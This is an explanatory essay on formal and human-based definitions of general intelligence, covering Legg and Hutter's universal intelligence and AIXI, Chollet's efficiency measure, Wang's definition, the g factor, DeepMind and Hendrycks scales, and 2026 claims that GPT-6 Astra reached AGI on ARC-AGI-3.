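A repaired proof would also have to take account of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method favour some patterns over others before it has seen any data. For example, the convolutional neural networks that succeeded on ImageNet have a structure that suits natural images. No bias helps with every conceivable problem (the no-free-lunch theorem states this precisely), but the right one can make a particular problem easy. Nobody knows whether engineers could find a bias that makes human behaviour as a whole easy to learn. An account of one of van Rooij's talks in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, qualifies the claim on this point, describing the learning problem as NP-hard "without additional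 assumptions on the class of models". People who design learning programs spend much of their time looking for such assumptions.

Defining human behaviour precisely enough for a proof may be the worst difficulty. Guerzhoy notes that one can't prove anything about the distribution of human behaviour without a mathematical definition of it, and nobody has one. If the definition picked out a single distribution that some known algorithm fits, learning it would be trivial in the technical sense, because a "learning method" could ignore the examples and print that algorithm. Intractability is a property of large families of problems, so a proof would need a family that is large enough to be hard to learn but includes only recognisably human behaviour.

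The theorem also doesn't support van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even its low standard. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, so a chatbot that usually gives a reply some person might have given is doing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the standard concerns what happens as situations become more complicated, and that success at any particular size proves nothing. That is correct, but it also means that the theorem doesn't predict failure at any particular size. Human situations are limited in length, and NP-hardness alone doesn't show whether the difficulty becomes serious at the length of a conversation, a career or something longer than any human life.

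Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. The dispute has changed little since then. In later work, van Rooij and Guest still cite the theorem as a reason for calling AI systems decoys.

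## Formal definitions of general intelligence

Van Rooij and colleagues judged Dr. Ingenia's algorithms by whether they behaved as a human might. People pass that test automatically, so it can't show whether human beings have general intelligence (premise 1). Testing that premise requires a definition that doesn't mention people. Several researchers have proposed one that applies to any agent (anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an octopus or a chess program).

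### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but different environments reward different things. Legg and Hutter borrowed this arrangement from animal training, because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog or an unfamiliar machine.

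One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. On each turn the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, weighted by simplicity and added up:

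Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments that a Turing machine could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
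- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

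There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all equal weight. They halve the weight for every extra bit of complexity, which makes simple environments count most. They defend this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

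The measure puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores low, because it is useless at everything except chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue, since many environments have some regularity it can use. Extending the table to cover the last two turns raises the score again, because it helps in environments such as one that rewards the agent only for doing something different from what it did the turn before. Looking ahead also raises the score, because an agent that considers only the next reward can miss a larger one later. In one environment, for example, such an agent rests at the bottom of a slide for a small reward instead of climbing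 for no reward and sliding down on the next turn for sixteen times as much.

By construction, no agent scores higher on this scale than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. On each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one by 2^(−K(μ)), and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

### A specialist against a generalist

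A small example shows how much agents' scores depend on the weights given to environments. Suppose there are only three environments: a lever that gives a reward when pressed, the game that rewards alternating between two actions, and chess. One agent is a generalist that learns slowly but can learn a little of anything, and the other is a specialist that plays perfect chess and does nothing else. Real environments would take far more bits to describe than these, but the scores would be calculated the same way.

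| Environment | Generalist's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 0.6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Alternation | 0.6 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Chess | 0.2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Score on machine A** | **0.475** | **0.125** | | |
| **Score on machine B** | **0.325** | **0.5** | | |

On machine A, the lever takes one bit to describe, alternation takes two and chess takes three, so the generalist wins easily. On machine B, chess takes one bit, the lever takes two and alternation takes three, so the specialist wins, even though neither agent has changed.

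Legg and Hutter call machines A and B reference machines. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K has no definite value until someone chooses a universal Turing machine to run the programs. For example, chess is very simple in a language with a built-in command for its rules. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the complexity of anything. That limit is usually good enough for measuring complexity, but the weights are powers of two, so a translator of only 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

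### How far the reference machine can change the ranking

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem in 2007 but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that it could be severe, and they called their results "entirely negative".

AIXI needs a reference machine too, because it uses the weights to predict what will happen. Leike and Hutter pick any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and describe an environment that acts normally while the agent follows the rule but permanently stops giving reward once the agent breaks it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment is so simple that AIXI starts out almost certain of being in it. While AIXI follows the rule, it sees what it would see in a normal environment, so it gets no evidence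 against this belief. It therefore keeps following the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. When its intelligence is measured with an ordinary reference machine, this version of AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

The measure can be manipulated as easily as the agent. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that never gives any reward to an agent that takes the same first action as an ordinary AIXI, and always gives the maximum reward to any other agent. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, a reference machine can be chosen that brings its score as close to the maximum as desired.

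The choice of reference machine matters much less when the task is only to predict. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that, for any computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by no more than a constant. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so it can correct a bad starting assumption. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if it avoids an action because it wrongly expects harm, it never learns that it was wrong.

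AIXI's Pareto optimality does not depend on the reference machine, but it does not show that AIXI is the best agent. An agent is Pareto optimal, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, if no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent has it. If a rival does better in some environment, the two agents must act differently at some point, and another environment rewards the original agent for its action at that point and punishes the rival.

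Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but no one has managed to say what makes a machine natural, so there is no agreed rule for excluding them. An attempt to calculate which machines are simplest, based on how easily they imitate one another, failed because the calculation has no solution. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but this requires choosing the standard. Short translators are also not enough on their own. If AIXI is made to obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, its machine needs only about ten extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one, although translation in the other direction takes more.

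### Computable approximations

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's score. Finding the shortest program for something means ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run for a very long time without any sign of whether they will stop. Turing proved that no program can always tell which programs stop, so K is uncomputable, and therefore so are Υ and AIXI.

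Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, a patterned sequence designed to pass them all would count as random. Legg and Hutter would rather have a clean definition and keep improving the tests.

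Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a version of a tiny programming language with eight basic symbols and used each program as an environment. Drawing symbols at random produces short programs more often than long ones, so the preference for simplicity needs no separate weighting. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

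In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, then an agent that only tracks the average reward for each action, then several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is in each situation. A computable approximation of AIXI scored highest, although it seemed to learn slowly and ranked differently in shorter trials. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or swapping the order of observations and rewards, made little difference.

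This is some evidence that an ordinary simple machine gives reasonable results, which is compatible with other machines giving absurd ones. But the variations were all small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness admit they have "only provided one data point". Their agents were also simple. The test didn't show whether the rankings of people, animals and advanced programs would survive a change of machine.

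Legg and Veness also consider a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, on which common real situations would have short programs. The score would then measure something people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes a related point about AIXI, which starts with no information about roads and would be a terrible driver, while a self-driving car with built-in knowledge does well on Earth and badly in most other environments. But a measure built around our world would not be universal. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) require that a universal test not favour any particular kind of intelligent system, and a simulation of life on Earth would favour whatever had evolved there.

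### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Leike and Hutter also prove that a finite table can score almost as well as AIXI. The table lists what AIXI would do in every situation during its first few turns. With enough turns, its score comes arbitrarily close to AIXI's, because their version of the measure gives very late rewards almost no weight. Like Ned Block's machine that converses by looking up stored replies, such a table could exist in principle, but nobody could compile it. Discussing Block's machine, Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever method or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in many environments.

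François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thinks this kind of indifference has misled the field. He argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is not evidence of intelligence unless one knows where the skill came from, because developers can produce as much skill as they want by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

Playing chess well is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and the ability they used would have let them learn many other things. People therefore reasonably treat good chess as a sign of intelligence in one another. Deep Blue's skill came largely from the intelligence of its programmers. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero was given only the rules and learned from 44 million games against itself, whereas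 a person who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000. Chollet argues that intelligence lies in the process of acquiring a skill, not in the skill itself. He thinks critics confuse the two when they complain that, whenever a machine masters something, people decide it didn't require thinking after all.

He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution is still missing from the shortest program that does as well as possible during training. It depends on the task and the training, not on the learner. Leaving out the weights for the value of each task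 and each level of skill, his formula comes down to this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

He expresses each quantity as a share of the information in the shortest adequate solution. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a game whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.15, so it scores 0.5/0.25 = 2. The second also has priors of 0.1 but needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.5/1 = 0.5. A program hard-coded with the entire solution has priors of 1 and needs no experience, so it also scores 0.5/1 = 0.5, however well it plays.

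The formula therefore gives a low score to the lookup table, because answers that somebody else stored in it count as priors. It still has the other problems of universal intelligence, because Chollet also measures information by the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute and which depends on a reference machine. He offers ARC as a practical alternative to calculating the formula. ARC is a set of visual puzzles that people can attempt using only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object.

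Chollet's definition also depends on which tasks are in the range, and he concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, much as an athletic body can manage many sports but would not survive on most planets. He rejects both the view that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs and the view that it is a blank slate that can learn anything. People can cope with tasks that neither they nor their ancestors ever met, but in his account those tasks still fall within the range of human experience. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but much worse at finding the longest route, although the two problems look almost the same when written down.

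Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, reaches a similar position by considering limits on computing resources. He thinks no system with realistic amounts of time and memory can be equally good at learning everything. In his view, human intelligence combines some real breadth with specialised mechanisms for problems that mattered in practice. He also thinks it quite unlikely that people have the highest possible general intelligence, even for the environment in which they evolved.

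### Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines an information-processing system as intelligent to the extent that it can adapt to its surroundings while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources". He first proposed this definition in 1995 and still used it in 2019. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis surveyed people about nine definitions, and Wang's was the most popular, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing.

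*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) defines "insufficient knowledge and resources" by three requirements. The system must be finite, with too little memory to store everything and too little time to process it. It must be open, meaning that its designers do not fix the content of its tasks before building it. It must also work in real time, with new demands arriving whether or not it has finished the old ones. To adapt, the system uses past experience to predict the future and divides its limited resources among unlimited demands. *On the universal definition of intelligence* adds that Wang also counts changing the environment to suit oneself as adapting.

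A program that sorts names alphabetically isn't intelligent by this standard, however fast it is, because it has a complete method for a fixed task and never changes. AIXI isn't intelligent by this standard either. It ranks first on Legg and Hutter's scale only because it is defined as having unlimited computation.

Legg and Hutter object that resource limits are either superfluous or wrong as part of a definition of intelligence. If every real system has limited resources, the definition need not say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller.

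Wang defines intelligence by the conditions a system must work under, and the rat and the human both satisfy them. The rat is therefore a fair objection to measuring intelligence as ability per unit of resources, but not to Wang's definition. The powerful computer is a harder example for him. A machine that solved every problem people could think of, without ever running short of computation, would certainly count as strong AI, even if Wang did not call it "intelligent".

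The two sides agree more closely about luck. Wang ties adaptation to effort rather than outcome, since a system that makes the best use of what it knows may still fail. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who accepts the thirteenth note, so a dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer. They handle such cases by averaging over many environments, which produces a numerical score. Wang's definition doesn't produce one, and *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) calls it useful for deciding whether a system is intelligent but problematic for measuring how intelligent it is.

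### Whether human beings qualify

Premise 1 is true on Legg and Hutter's measure but not very informative, because every agent has a score, even one that acts at random, and no point on the scale marks the beginning of general intelligence. Nobody knows how people would score. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis Hutter supervised, Majeed (2021) assumes that general-purpose intelligence is what separates humans from ants. Legg and Hutter were less confident. They pointed out that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs.

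The little evidence available suggests that they had reason to wonder. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) gave people and programs the same interactive test in small artificial worlds of three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that the humans did no better than a simple form of Q-learning, which is little more than a table of numbers. They suspect that the worlds had a random structure that suits programs better than people, and think the test departs a long way from universal intelligence.

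If people did equally badly on the full measure, a table of numbers would be at least as generally intelligent as a human, and strong AI would already have existed in 2011, which hardly anyone would accept. More plausibly, a measure dominated by simple abstract environments leaves out most of what people mean when they call humans generally intelligent. Changing the reference machine could raise the human score. But if human behaviour is computable, a reference machine could be chosen to put any given person near the top of the scale, and another could be chosen to do the same for an agent that does nothing.

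The measure also makes the brain almost irrelevant as an existence proof. Computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI, so for any person who scores below AIXI, some computable agent scores higher. This theorem shows that strong AI in this sense is possible in principle, and it would hold even if brains had never existed. But it guarantees only an enormous lookup table that nobody could write down, so it doesn't support the practical reading of premise 3.

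Chollet's definition also lacks a threshold, and the human score on it depends on the range of tasks. People are the best known example of learning new skills quickly when the tasks are drawn from human experience, but there is no reason to expect them to do well across all possible tasks. Whatever children inherit that helps them learn language from so few words lowers their score, because the definition counts it as a prior. A fair comparison with a machine would require estimating how much people inherit from evolution, which nobody can do precisely.

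Humans clearly qualify as intelligent under Wang's definition. They are finite, they meet situations nobody prepared them for, and they have to act before they have finished thinking. An octopus that learns to open a container of food probably qualifies too. The definition therefore supports the claim that humans are intelligent but does not separate them from many other animals. It also has no scale, so it can't be used to determine when a machine has become at least equal to a person. For that comparison, the argument from human existence has to use humans themselves as the threshold.

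## Definitions that take human beings as the standard

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and they call one of the things they measure "general intelligence". Their results don't settle premise 1, which is about how much people can do, because the psychologists' term describes how people differ from one another.

### The g factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's performance in several school subjects and in telling musical notes apart. Children who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no such connection. In Spearman's data the correlation was 0.83 between Classics and French and 0.40 between music and telling notes apart, and no pair had a negative correlation. Psychologists have since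 found the same pattern in nearly every collection of mental tests.

Spearman proposed that a single factor, which he called g, affects every score:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

Here λᵢ, the test's loading, is how strongly g affects the score, and sᵢ is whatever else affects that test alone. The scores and g each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the s terms are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best fit the observed correlations. For Spearman's data, the loadings include 0.958 for Classics, 0.882 for French, 0.750 for mathematics and 0.646 for music. The six loadings roughly reproduce all fifteen correlations. For example, the product for Classics and French is 0.84, close to the observed 0.83, and the product for mathematics and music is 0.48, where Spearman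 observed 0.51.

A person's standing on g is a weighted combination of their test scores, and an IQ score is usually a good estimate of it. In most sets of tests, g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences among people's scores. Some tests correlate with each other more closely than a single factor predicts, so later theories added several broad abilities, such as memory and visual processing, below g.

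The g factor is based on differences between people, so it does not measure how broad human ability is. Nearly every adult knows that a glass will break if it falls on concrete. This knowledge is useful, but it contributes almost nothing to g because people hardly differ in it. A population in which everyone had the same high abilities would have no g factor. If everyone's score on every test fell by the same amount, the correlations between tests and their g loadings would not change.

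Factor analysis would also find a "general" factor in things that are not general. Suppose somebody takes a program that can only play chess, runs it on twenty computers of different speeds, and tests each one on openings, endgames and tactical puzzles. The faster computers will tend to do better on all three, so the scores will correlate and a single factor will explain most of the differences.

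The correlations don't require a single underlying ability. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, suggested that the mind might consist of many independent units, with each test drawing on some of them. If one test draws on a random fraction p₁ of the units and another on a fraction p₂, they will share some units by chance, and their scores will correlate at about √p₁ × √p₂. When every test uses half the units, every correlation is about 0.5. This has the same form as a product of loadings, so factor analysis will produce a g factor even though such a mind has no single underlying ability. The g factor is therefore compatible with the suspicion, raised in the LessWrong discussion, that people have "just a bundle of hacks".

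IQ tests are even less informative about machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that language models can already score above the human average on them. In people, a good score may go with a wider set of abilities, but a program can solve the puzzles without having any of those other abilities.

### What it would mean to match a human

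Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He says he chose this standard because the brain is the only existence proof we have that general intelligence is possible. In the argument from human existence, the brain is evidence that strong AI can exist, and Hassabis also uses it to define AGI.

"The human mind" could mean one person's mind or everybody's taken together. Taken together, human minds can discover general relativity and interpret for a Mandarin speaker in court, but Einstein, the only person who discovered general relativity, could not have done the interpreting. A machine with every capability that any human has shown would be far more capable than any individual. Human beings prove that each of those capabilities can exist in some brain, but not that one system can have them all.

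OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI in more commercial terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so the definition covers more than thinking. The standard also changes over time, because work that a machine can do cheaply tends to lose its market value. An ordinary person would not meet this standard, because it requires outperforming humans. Strictly speaking, then, the existence of humans shows that matching human workers is possible but leaves open whether anything can outperform them at most of their work.

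In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single threshold with a scale. They rated a system's performance separately from its breadth, which is either narrow or general. The lowest level above no AI is "emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" means at least the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at least the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. They rated Deep Blue as virtuoso but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI. They did not think any general system had reached the competent level.

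The comparison group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill. A machine that translates as well as the median person would not count as a competent translator, because the median person speaks too few languages. By the same standard, most people are at best "emerging" at most skilled work. They could learn some of it well, but nobody has time to learn it all.

### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

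*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn a human standard into a number. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and it calls humans the only existing example of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by factor analysis of a century of tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers, with a general factor called g at the top, 16 broad abilities below it in one standard version, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical and sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and grouped the rest under ten headings. Each heading is worth 10%, and a score of 100%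 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
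| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The ten abilities are divided into specific tasks. Within general knowledge, for instance, common sense, science, social science, history and culture count for 2% each. The common-sense questions include what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, so the list covers some knowledge that nearly all adults share. There is no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand on the tasks described, and may add better tests as they appear.

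GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something from recent experience and keep it. Henry Molaison had a similar gap after brain surgery in 1953. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he could hardly form new memories. Most people would not say that he had lost his general intelligence, even though few employers would have hired him for a job he had to learn.

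The total depends on decisions that the psychological theory does not settle. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If it counted for nothing, GPT-5 would score 63%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give zero, which is a reasonable result for anyone who thinks a mind needs all ten. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a general form of this criticism. Researchers cannot revise the underlying theory to suit a verdict on AI, which is an advantage, but they still choose the weights, how to combine the scores, and the conditions under which a machine may use its memory. The definition also does not state whether a system must act on its own initiative or only answer when prompted.

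Hendrycks and colleagues intended their score for machines, and it gives odd results for people. The writer Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and later earned a university degree, would lose all 20% for visual and auditory processing and part of the mark for working memory. Many adults would also lose marks because they have forgotten calculus or never learned it. A perfect score describes an idealised well-educated person. Unlike the collective reading of Hassabis's definition, the score does not combine everyone's expertise into one superhuman standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict which jobs a machine could take over.

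### Learning, doing and the charge of circularity

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must be able to do tasks straight away or only to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. The range can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

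A person who has never touched a piano cannot play one but can learn to. Definitions based on what humans can already do therefore tend to describe humanity as a whole, while definitions based on what they can learn can describe an individual. For example, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC puzzles, defines AGI in terms of learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The main definitions compare roughly as follows.

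| Definition | Doing or learning | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Doing | Every computable environment |
| Hassabis | Doing | Human cognitive capabilities |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly doing | Abilities of a well-educated adult |
| OpenAI's charter | Doing | Most economically valuable work |
| ARC Prize | Learning | Any skill a human can acquire |

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition to describe something achievable, be consistent, and let people measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable, because no finite system could do well across every computable environment. They reject the charter's definition because testing it would take an ever-growing list of tasks. They also reject the definitions from Hassabis and from Hendrycks and colleagues because, in their view, a standard based on one species cannot be general.

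Goldfeder and colleagues' main complaint is that the reasoning is circular. People define generality as the sort of ability humans have, and then present humans as the best example of it. Someone who says humans can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing to chess, has drawn all the examples from things humans do. Goldfeder and colleagues think human intelligence is specialised, and suspect that people call it general partly out of self-flattery and partly because it is hard to notice one's own blind spots.

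A sample can define a standard without circularity, however. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was defined as the length of a particular metal bar kept near Paris. Surveyors could measure roads and fields by comparing them with copies of the bar, but they could not discover that the bar itself was a metre long, because that was true by definition. Humans can define the standard for AGI in the same way. They then meet it by definition, but whether a machine has reached the human level is an empirical question.

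The argument from human existence can still work despite this circularity. If "general intelligence" means the abilities that people have, premise 1 is trivial, but the conclusion that a machine could have those abilities is still a substantial claim, and the one that interests most people. The circularity is a problem when someone also infers that because people are "general", they or a machine like them could solve problems of every kind, which a definition based on a sample can't support.

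Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using humans as the standard and ask why it shouldn't be apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling. Humans are a practical choice because people want to know whether machines will be able to do what people do, which was already Gubrud's concern in 1997. That justifies using humans as the standard for this purpose, but it doesn't justify treating a machine as unintelligent because it lacks some human ability, just as people aren't unintelligent because they lack a dolphin's echolocation. Hassabis's definition is easiest to defend as a sufficient condition, because a system that could do everything the human mind can do would be at least as general as the only undisputed example. A system that fell short might still be general in some other way.

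Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the word "general" and aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They expect it to consist of specialised systems instead of one that does everything, because capacity used for one task is not available for another. For example, they think folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to different AIs.

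The definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence has some of the faults its proponents find in other definitions. Measuring how quickly a system learns also requires choosing what it should learn, and they don't say how to decide which tasks are useful. Half of the definition still refers to what humans can do. Superhuman adaptable intelligence may be achievable, but human beings are not an existence proof of it, since no person learns to exceed humans at everything.

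Recent results give mixed support to the claim that specialized systems outperform general ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a general-purpose model that also writes software. It scored 64.9%, higher than most systems built specifically to control robots. OpenAI's rival model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 29.8%. Some specialized systems apparently still did better than Fable, and one with the same resources might do better still.

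### Claims that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that "AGI" had become a marketing term. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

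AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Much of the public evidence concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and people could solve all of the games.

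Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features designed by the model's developer, which in Astra's case preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can continue. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a comparison, published by TNW and others, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

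The two scores reflect different ideas about what counts as part of the system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for the more generous arrangement in July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes. Using the same harness for everyone also allows comparison between models from different companies.

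With the developer's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By that measure, it learned the games more efficiently than people do. But people almost certainly used far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a brain uses in a 90-minute session of about nine games would cost 0.6 cents. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, although that price covers more than electricity. A definition that requires a machine to learn "as efficiently" as a human therefore has to specify which resource counts.

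ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

OpenAI's own definition is harder to apply. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on real professional work, and treats it as an open question whether Astra meets the charter's economic standard. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor had on an independent version of that test, covering 44 occupations. Astra scored 41.4% on a test of business tasks that run through several applications. One would expect better results from a system that outperforms people at most valuable work, though these don't prove that Astra fails the charter's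 standard, because the scores don't measure how people would do on the same tasks.

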